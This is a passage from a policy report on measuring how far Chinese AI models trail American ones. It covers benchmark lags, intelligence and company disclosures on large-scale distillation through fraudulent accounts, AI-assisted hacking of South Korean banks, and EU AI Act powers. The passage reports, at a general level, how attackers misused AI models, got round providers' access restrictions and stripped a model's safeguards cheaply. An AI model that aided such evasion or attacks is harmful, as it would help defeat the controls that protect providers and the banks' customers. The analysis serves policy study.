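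lag between finished models = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

If Chinese models came out four months after American ones, but American companies waited two months to release a finished model and Chinese companies waited two weeks, the real lag would be five and a half months. If the delays were reversed, it would be two and a half months. scaling01 suspects that American companies wait longer, partly because they do more safety testing, which could add about a month to the lag. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies has the dates to prove it.

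The correction also applies only to models that developers eventually release. Developers in both countries have models in training, or finished ones that they use only in-house. Every estimate in this section compares released models, so none can measure the gap between the two countries' best models today.

### Turning points into months

Testers measure scores, and then convert the gap into time. The conversion depends on how fast the leading models have been improving:

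months behind = score gap ÷ points the frontier gains per month

The same gap in scores can mean different lags in months, depending on how fast the American frontier has been improving. Suppose a Chinese model scores 60 on some index and the best American model scores 68. If the American frontier has been gaining one point a month, it passed 60 eight months ago, but if it has been gaining four points a month, it passed 60 only two months ago.

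The frontier has advanced at very different speeds. On CAISI's scale, American models gained about 200 points in six months, from about 800 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 999 with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. GPT-5.5 added another 261 points by April. A model 200 points behind would be six months behind at the earlier speed and about two months behind at the later one. So when American models are improving quickly, a Chinese model can be only a few months behind and still be much weaker.

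The estimated lag also depends on which developer's rate of progress the tester uses to convert a score gap into months. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's scores on Epoch's index were rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by 14.3. Epoch found an average gap of eight points, which is just under four months of progress at Anthropic's rate but almost seven at OpenAI's.

A lag in months can also be converted into a difference in ability. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and promotes open software, based this on data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models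 can. scaling01 puts the doubling time for coding at about four months, in which case the same lag would mean tasks about 2.1 times as long.

A small gap in points can also be mistaken for a short lag. On April 30, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put V4 Pro at 52 and GPT-5.5 at 60. The next day, CAISI published its estimate of an eight-month lag. The eight-point gap is easy to confuse with the eight-month estimate, but the two figures are unrelated.

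All these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese ones are now. Defenders would rather know how long it will be until a model as good as today's best is free to download, which may be longer or shorter. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind, but expected Moonshot to need nearly nine months to match Mythos Preview. It may have taken about seven, since by November 4 K3.1 Pro had a higher score on Artificial Analysis's index than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 had rated almost level with Mythos Preview. The forecast used a different index, so this is only a rough check.

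### "Open-weight" and "Chinese"

Mozilla compared open models with closed ones, regardless of country. Tom's Hardware presented the result as a gap between China and the United States in its headline, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. UK AISI and Epoch AI also compare open models with closed ones, and readers often treat their results as measures of the gap between the two countries.

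Treating the gap between open and closed models as China's lag does little harm in 2026, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. In July 2024 it would have made Chinese developers seem much closer to the frontier than they were. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out that month, by Raschka's count. DeepSeek V3, released five months later, was almost ten months behind on the Intelligence Index.

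It could become wrong again. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. Ergo was about six months behind, but the next American open-weight model might not be. Studies of open-weight models also leave out closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's strongest Qwen models. If Moonshot or Z.ai kept the weights of their strongest models private too, the measured gap for open-weight models would grow even if Chinese developers were catching up.

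### Which claims the evidence supports

The best released Chinese models are months behind the best released American ones, probably two to eight, depending on the skill. Testers with different interests agree on this. Mozilla wants open models to succeed and CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American companies, yet their general estimates are less than four months apart.

Four to seven months is a reasonable range for the lag in hacking. CAISI, UK AISI and Epoch AI all got figures in this range, using different tests and, in Epoch's case, a newer model. Members of Congress have claimed that the usual assumption of a six-month lag no longer holds for cyber, and the lower end of the range partly supports this.

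It is much less clear that China is catching up. UK AISI found a narrower gap in hacking than in 2025, but Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but CAISI had changed its tests in between. People pick trends in both directions from these figures.

An official could defend saying, for example, that when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026, the model matched a general score that an American model on public sale had reached about two months earlier. "China is six months behind" is too vague to be true or false, and "China has caught up" is true of a few skills, such as web design in July, but false in general.

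The size of the lag hardly matters for some decisions. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A company that is slow to install updates is equally exposed to such attacks whether GLM-5.3 is four months behind the frontier or seven.

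## What do intelligence agencies and American companies report?

Benchmark testing is possible only after a release, but intelligence agencies and American AI companies sometimes learn about a Chinese model earlier. The agencies publish very little of what they know, and the companies tend to publish what supports their arguments to the US government.

### What secret collection can add

DeepSeek's paper gives the number of permitted chips it used to train V3, but an intelligence agency can look for chips that a developer does not want to disclose. It can intercept messages between resellers, compare customs records, or ask a friendly intelligence service in Southeast Asia to inspect a warehouse. Some of this work leads to prosecutions. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's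 H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors have to prove such claims, which makes court records better evidence than most intelligence summaries. But these records cover only the smugglers that investigators have caught, and they seldom show which developer got the chips.

Satellites can photograph data centres, and a site's power supply puts a rough limit on how many chips it can run. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server, network and cooling. A site with a 100-megawatt supply could therefore run about:

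100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 71,000 chips

The photograph doesn't show whether the halls are full, which chips they hold or who rents them. Tender documents and intercepted messages can fill some of those gaps. Even perfect coverage of China would miss the chips that Chinese developers use abroad. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) lists restricted American chips rented through cloud services in third countries among the supplies that China's AI industry can't do without.

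It is harder to learn what Beijing tells developers in private or how well an unreleased model performs. An agency needs intercepted messages or an inside source for that. If it could read the engineers' messages, it might see a new model's early test scores months before the launch. But the information would quickly go out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after it released GLM-5.2, so a report that spent six weeks in translation, analysis and review could easily arrive after the model was released.

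### What the agencies have published

Each year the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American agencies, publishes an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment. In 2025 the agencies reported that Beijing wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. China's State Council had announced a similar ambition in a public plan in 2017. In 2026 the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" to the United States, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The agencies could have learned both things from public sources.

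The National Interest (2026) described the 2026 assessment as sharper than the intelligence analysis in the administration's strategy documents, but criticized it for hedging on specific hacking operations by adversaries. Unclassified assessments often have this weakness because the details that would make a judgment useful could also reveal how the agencies obtained them.

The Director's staff has included an office for economic security and emerging technology, which coordinates work on subjects like Chinese AI. Outsiders can't tell how many people there follow DeepSeek or how often they have been right, because most of the agencies' record on Chinese AI is classified. The public part is a poor guide to the quality of the rest, since agencies usually keep their successes secret and their failures sometimes leak.

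The agencies and the White House became much more specific in 2026, when they addressed distillation. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. He promised that the government would share intelligence about the tactics used with American companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

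In a joint advisory on September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed which American models each firm had targeted and how the firms disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 the firms had taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

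The agencies also called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy. According to CyberScoop, they based this conclusion on the scale of the campaigns. That is a large inference, because counting requests can show that a company copied a lot, but not how much of its progress came from its other work.

The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government, which they thought was "likely" aware of the campaigns. American intelligence analysts normally use "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies used the word that way, they saw a 20 to 45 percent chance that Beijing didn't know.

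The agencies presumably got much of their evidence from the American companies, since the requests arrived on the companies' servers. So where the advisory matches Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier reports, it may not be independent confirmation of them.

### How American companies find out

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Chinese developers can get access through resellers, which spread requests across many false accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

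A single request rarely exposes a developer. Asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning is normal, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic then looks at technical details such as internet addresses and payment methods to work out who is behind the traffic. In some cases, other companies have seen the same users on their own platforms.

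In February 2026 Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three developers with "high confidence".

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies on censored topics | Request data that led to particular researchers |
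| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, computer use, vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

The MiniMax case is the most interesting one for strategic warning because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could see which skills MiniMax was trying to improve, something it could not have learned from a benchmark, but it still didn't know how good the model would be. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

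OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo on the subject the same month, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. OpenAI reported that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions. Anthropic's disclosure is easier to analyse because it gives a count for each developer. Google documented similar activity against its models without naming anyone, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. As early as 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they associated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface.

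Companies also investigate customers who use their models for crime or spying. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers had apparently preferred an American model despite the risk that Anthropic would catch them. A government could take this as a sign that Chinese models weren't good enough yet, though Claude Code may just have been convenient.

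The companies' tests of rival models, such as Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3, resemble the government tests and have the same limits.

### How much do Chinese models depend on copying?

Anthropic's numbers are large, but training a model takes far more text than that. Suppose each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess. The three campaigns together would then have produced:

16.55 million × 2,000 ≈ 33 billion tokens

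That fits the agencies' "billions of tokens", but it is only about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, so copying on this scale couldn't replace pre-training.

These exchanges could matter a great deal in post-training, which uses much less data than pretraining. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a fine-tuning stage with about 800,000 examples. Anthropic's count of 13 million exchanges for MiniMax is about 16 times that number, while its count of 150,000 for DeepSeek is less than a fifth of it. The comparison is rough because an agent can need dozens of exchanges for one task, and Anthropic's figures concern later models than R1. DeepSeek, the firm that American politicians mention most, had by far the smallest count of the three firms.

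A small count can also understate the help a developer received. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and Anthropic believes it was using Claude as a "reward model", which scores the answers of a model in training. A modest number of accurate grades may help more than a much larger amount of ordinary text. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from the Chinese model. A developer could then benefit from Claude without opening an account.

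Some of the traffic, however, may have been unrelated to training. Engineers at Chinese developers presumably use Claude to write ordinary code, as engineers elsewhere do, and resellers mix many customers' requests. Anthropic says the pattern of requests differed from normal use, but it published totals and descriptions rather than the logs, so outsiders can't check how it separated training traffic from normal use.

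Even complete logs would show only what a developer collected. Measuring how much the outputs improved a model would require training it once with them and once without, then comparing the results. Only the model's developer has the data to do this. Moonshot made that kind of comparison for the hacking material it removed from K3.1 Pro.

A cruder test is whether Chinese progress slows when American companies get better at blocking copying, as it should if Chinese models depend mainly on it. Kratsios argued similarly in April that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models. Anthropic had tightened its checks by February, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro all came out later in the year with no obvious increase in their lag behind American models. This counts somewhat against the strongest version of the claim, but the blocking may not have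 worked, or the developers may have been using outputs they already had. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's improvement to post-training, where copied outputs would help most, so both sides could cite that release.

Chan, who doubts that distillation fully explains Chinese progress, also points to China's large supply of researchers. By Chan's figures, the share of Chinese researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reached as much as half in 2022. In its April investigation, the House Select Committee took nearly the opposite view, that China could not field a competitive industry without stolen capabilities and foreign chips, memory and chipmaking tools. The evidence fits a position between the two, in which distillation saves Chinese developers time and money on particular skills but can't explain the designs and training methods in their papers.

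The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. It had also said that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. These general denials don't address the accounts and dates. The most specific reply from a developer is still DeepSeek's answer to the reviewers of its R1 paper, which concerned an older model.

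A better defence is that almost everyone distils. Anthropic says that AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, and the three agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Fortune (2026) asked where copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Using false accounts is harder to excuse. But for assessing Chinese progress, the relevant question is whether a developer's model would be much worse without Claude, not whether the developer broke Anthropic's terms of service.

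### The House committees' report

On November 20, 2026, two House committees published a report that combined company documents with secret intelligence. The committees' chairs are Republicans John Moolenaar (Select Committee on China) and Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security Committee). They wanted to know why American companies build Chinese open-weight models into their products, where those models come from, and whether the United States offers a good alternative, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

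The committees spent seven months on it. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and academics. The report, on the House Homeland Security Committee's website, has a classified annex that the public can't read. Its five findings are roughly these:

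- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
- They choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help to supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
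- Beijing promotes open-weight models in order to make other countries dependent on them, and Chinese developers have started to charge for what they once gave away.
- The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave.

Companies' internal evaluation records may be the most useful evidence for judging capability. A company choosing a model for its own product has good reason to test it honestly, because it bears the consequences of a bad choice. But companies seldom publish these records, and the records concern only the companies' own work. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. If a model handled guests' complaints well, Airbnb might never notice that it was six months behind at mathematics.

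On distillation, the committees relied at least partly on the September advisory. If the advisory drew on Anthropic's and OpenAI's logs, the same evidence appears in the company disclosures, the advisory and the House report, and a reader who counts them as three independent sources will be too confident. The classified briefings may contain independent evidence, such as intercepted messages in which a developer discusses its copying, but the public can't know whether they do.

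The committees' boldest claim is that one can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas critical to national security, particularly hacking. To support this, they cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks by itself, at a level comparable to a model that had been too dangerous for general release "just five months earlier". They also cite CAISI's assessment of the model and say that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

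The Zhipu model is GLM-5.3, and the American developer, which the chairmen's foreword doesn't name in that passage, is Anthropic. All of this evidence was already public, so a British official could have reached the same view in September without a classified briefing.

Whether the claim is right depends on what the six-month assumption meant. It has held up well as an estimate of the average lag in hacking, but it failed with GLM-5.3 as a guarantee that defenders would have at least six months before a dangerous new ability became free to download. The committees' use of "safely" suggests that they meant the guarantee. In June, CNAS (2026) had argued for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. It also wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, whereas CAISI took about three weeks to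 assess GLM-5.2.

The committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models and a ban on those models in federal contract work. The two chairmen had already urged President Trump to support cheap American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. The committees' findings on price and dependence support that policy, which is a reason to read them carefully, although Airbnb's reasons for picking a model are independent of the chairmen's politics.

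### The South Korean bank breaches

Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, somebody hacked into several of South Korea's largest banks. The committees present this as an early warning and say, citing public reports, that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Other reporting supports this, with some complications. The tool, ARTEX, automates security tests, and a Chinese engineer had put it online earlier in the year. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that ARTEX isn't an AI model and works with ChatGPT and Claude as well as DeepSeek. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that the attacker mainly ran ARTEX on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but also used GLM-5.3 and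 Grok 4.6 (from the American developer xAI) in separate Claude Code sessions.

AsiaOne reports that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so these accounts don't make clear whether Claude or another model answered. Either way, the attacker used both American and Chinese products, so "a Chinese AI attack" would be a poor description.

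It's also unclear who the attacker was. CrowdStrike thought, with moderate confidence, that it was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, and didn't link the attack to any known group. It based this assessment on the choice of ARTEX and on prompts in Chinese. In one session, the attacker asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province, but had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. A man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report told reporters he knew nothing about it. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, warned against blaming China because of a Chinese-language tool, since anyone can download one (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*).

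The number of known victims rose as firms checked their systems. On October 6, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported that at least seven institutions and 68,000 people were affected. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reported that by October 14 regulators had found 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, which included names and national registration numbers but apparently no account or card numbers. A breach at the online retailer Coupang the year before had affected 33 million users.

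The banks' weak security also made the attacks fairly easy. Regulators inspected 555 financial firms and found security problems at 130, including missing updates and systems that manufacturers no longer supported. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, said the attacker came in through supporting networks, which are less secure than the banks' core systems. Lim thought human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale.

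The breaches are good evidence that cheap AI lets an attacker try many weak targets quickly, but much weaker evidence that Chinese models are near the frontier in hacking. V4.1-Flash is presumably one of DeepSeek's smaller models, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the attacker needed the sophisticated abilities that worried GLM-5.3's testers. The committees' warning about downloadable hacking tools is fair, but the Korean case provides little evidence about the six-month lag.

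### Can interested evidence be trusted?

Anthropic openly uses its distillation disclosure to support export controls. It argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed, when much of that progress came from American models. It adds that large-scale copying requires advanced chips, so the controls limit that too. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* says instead that distillation lets a developer avoid the expensive computing that the controls are meant to deny. Both can be true, since fine-tuning a small model on copied answers takes far fewer chips than long reinforcement learning runs.

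Anthropic has a commercial interest as well. Its customers can switch to Kimi or GLM for much less money, but may hesitate if the cheaper model appears to be stolen. The agencies are biased toward warning too often, because an analyst who misses a Chinese breakthrough may have to explain it to Congress, while one who overwarns mostly loses readers' attention. These biases can shape the public record without anyone lying, because the companies choose which cases to publish and the agencies choose which judgments to declassify.

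Outsiders can still check a good deal of this. CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute, for example, have tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability themselves. OpenAI and Google both reported copying similar to what Anthropic described, although as its competitors they would have some reason to object if it exaggerated. Reuters examined more than 80 academic papers and patent applications and found evidence in Chinese researchers' own publications that institutions linked to the Chinese military had used American models' outputs to train their own, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

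Anthropic's claim about the 16 million exchanges is harder to check. The company could let an outside auditor examine a sample of its logs in confidence, to see whether the requests looked like training data and whether the evidence linking them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax was sound. UK AISI is an obvious candidate because it already works with Anthropic. A Chinese developer could also try to clear its name by letting an auditor search its training data in confidence. Neither audit would help verify the intelligence agencies' judgments, because an outsider can't ask to see a source whose existence is secret.

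## Can allied governments check American assessments?

An ally can check an American test of a Chinese open-weight model by downloading the model and testing it too. Hardware isn't a serious obstacle, since Kimi K3's weights would fit on four servers with eight H200 chips each, which would cost about $2,300 a day to rent at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Skilled testers and secret test questions are scarcer, and some allies have far more of both than others. Claims about chips, copying or unreleased models are much harder to check.

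### Britain

If Washington said nothing about Chinese AI, Britain would probably still learn more than most other allies. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has private sets of more than 280 questions each in chemistry and biology, on which experts score about 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. It also checked in a real laboratory whether some laboratory procedures that models wrote would work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, and Britain could use its own questions to find out how much the model knows.

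The public learns little about China from most of this work. The *Trends Report* doesn't name the models behind its results, so an official in Ottawa can't tell which, if any, were Chinese. Its estimate that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months came from outside data.

The July 2026 hacking study is more useful because it names GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it put four to seven months behind. UK AISI didn't run either model through its developer's service, so it didn't have to show its questions to Z.ai or DeepSeek. It planned to test Kimi K3 the same way once the weights were out, and to keep testing leading open-weight models. But the study covers only hacking, and the institute warns against drawing conclusions about other skills, so the results can't confirm or refute CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind in general ability.

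A tester also needs American models for comparison to estimate a lag. UK AISI's early access to them depends partly on Washington, as September's brief dispute over an American review showed. Without early access, Britain could still buy access to the public versions, although their safeguards might block some of the hacking tests.

### Other allies' testers

Japan's AI Safety Institute has published its own test of a Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The October results support Z.ai's and CAISI's accounts of a large improvement in hacking over GLM-5.2, but a comparison between two Chinese models doesn't show how far either trails the American ones.

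South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, but its best-known official check of a Chinese model came from its spy agency. In February 2025 the National Intelligence Service reported that DeepSeek's app collected too much personal data and answered some questions differently depending on the language. For example, it gave Korea as the origin of kimchi when asked in Korean, but China when asked in Chinese. These findings were useful to a ministry deciding whether to allow the app, but not for estimating how far China lags in AI.

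Singapore's safety institute is based at Nanyang Technological University. The country also has engineers who work directly with Chinese models. In 2025, its national AI programme built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. People who adapt a model for months learn a lot about its strengths and weaknesses, even if they never publish a benchmark.

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and Australia announced one a year later. Both governments restricted DeepSeek's app on official devices in early 2025, mainly because of worries about data. A small institute can run tests with Inspect, software that UK AISI gives away, but it would still need its own secret test questions and people who can tell a weak model from a badly configured one.

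The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more legal power than any of these institutes but fewer testers than Britain's institute. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit has 36 people. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the research group Pour Demain considered the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can hire independent experts for evaluations, but it hasn't announced an evaluation of a Chinese model.

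### What the EU can demand by law

The EU can question a Chinese developer without an agreement. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, posting a model on a public download site counts as placing it on the market. If the developer clearly excludes Europe, the guidelines instead treat a European company that builds the model into its own product as the provider. That company would probably know very little about how the model was trained.

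The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documents ready for the AI Office. An annex, reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, lists what the documents must contain. Chinese technical reports leave out much of this information.

| Subject | DeepSeek's V3 report | What the AI Office can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Amount and general type | Type, origin, and how the developer obtained and selected it |
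| Computing power | GPU-hours for the official run | Total operations, training time and related details |
| Energy | Not given | Known or estimated use |
| Tests | Scores the developer chose | The testing process and its results |

Developers of open-source models are exempt from providing these documents. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, design and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A custom licence may not qualify if it restricts who can use the model or how. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, so whether the exemption applies depends partly on that licence's terms.

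The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier estimate, V3 took about 3.29 × 10²⁴, a third of that. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would cross the line at:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 45 trillion tokens

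That is about three times as much text as DeepSeek used for V3. Kimi K3 has four times as many total parameters and may well exceed the threshold, although the estimate depends on how many are active.

The AI Office can demand the full documents only if a model is over the threshold or otherwise not exempt, but it would need those documents to find the computing figure that shows whether the model is over the threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate the figure, from the hardware or from the number of parameters. Both usually require information only the developer has, such as how long the chips ran or how much text they processed. The collection also discusses how hard it is to verify training runs, including those a developer never declared.

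The AI Office has two ways around this. *Article 91* lets it request any additional information it needs to check a provider's compliance, which should include whether the exemption applies. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, even if its training stayed below the threshold.

If documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets it demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. This adds little for a model that anyone can download, but it would be far more valuable for a closed Chinese model sold in Europe, such as one of Alibaba's strongest Qwen models, because testers could demand access that ordinary customers don't get.

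The Act could provide some early warning. It requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which a developer often knows before training ends. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a Chinese company could decline to notify the Commission on the grounds that it hadn't yet decided whether to offer the model in Europe.

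### Has the EU used these powers on Chinese companies?

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) reports that supervision of models released before August 2, 2025 does not start until August 2027. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which did the most to make European governments notice Chinese AI, will be more than two and a half years old by then.

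None of the best-known Chinese developers has signed the EU's code of practice, which offers companies a ready-made way to show that they comply. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. Signing is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must show the Commission in some other way that it meets its duties.

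The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

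The Commission hasn't published the list of recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia, but the Asian recipients could be in Japan or South Korea rather than China. In October, *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies the Commission had asked about attacks by out-of-control AI systems. No public account names a Chinese recipient, but there might still be one, especially since the Commission wrote to companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data.

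A Chinese developer might also refuse to answer. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval, and a developer could argue that this covers requests from the AI Office. The EU may therefore need China's cooperation to get a full answer, even though it can request the information without it.

The penalty for refusing is limited too. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million would face at most €15 million. The Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. It could order the company to withdraw a model from the market, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded. Alibaba, which sells cloud services and goods in Europe, has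 much more to lose than Moonshot.

Even a complete answer might not reach the officials who follow Chinese progress. The AI Office collects these documents to check compliance and has to protect trade secrets in them. The law allows it to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under a confidentiality arrangement. A French official who wanted DeepSeek's chip count to assess export controls couldn't get it just by asking the office.

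### What privacy regulators learned about DeepSeek

European and Korean regulators have used privacy law to try to get information from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected, whether it stored the data in China, and what information it used to train its models. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority called this answer completely insufficient and, on January 30, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The authority didn't get an answer about the training data, which would have interested anyone studying how DeepSeek built its models.

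South Korea did better. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads of its app in February. The Korean regulator then found that the app had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. It had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's interface, and had stopped sending it prompts in April. Downloads resumed later that month.

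The Korean regulator also got DeepSeek to let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. This confirmed that DeepSeek had been training on user prompts, but did not show how many it used or whether they improved the models. The name of a cloud supplier is also a small clue about the company's infrastructure.

Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to make its data transfers to China comply with European law or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did neither, and in June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

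These inquiries concerned where users' data went, so they revealed little about what the models could do. But they suggest that DeepSeek cooperates when a regulator can threaten something it values. South Korea settled its dispute while the app was off the market, but Italy got little more than a denial. None of the three regulators could affect the published weights, which people in all three countries could still download and run without sending DeepSeek any data.

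### What allies take from Washington

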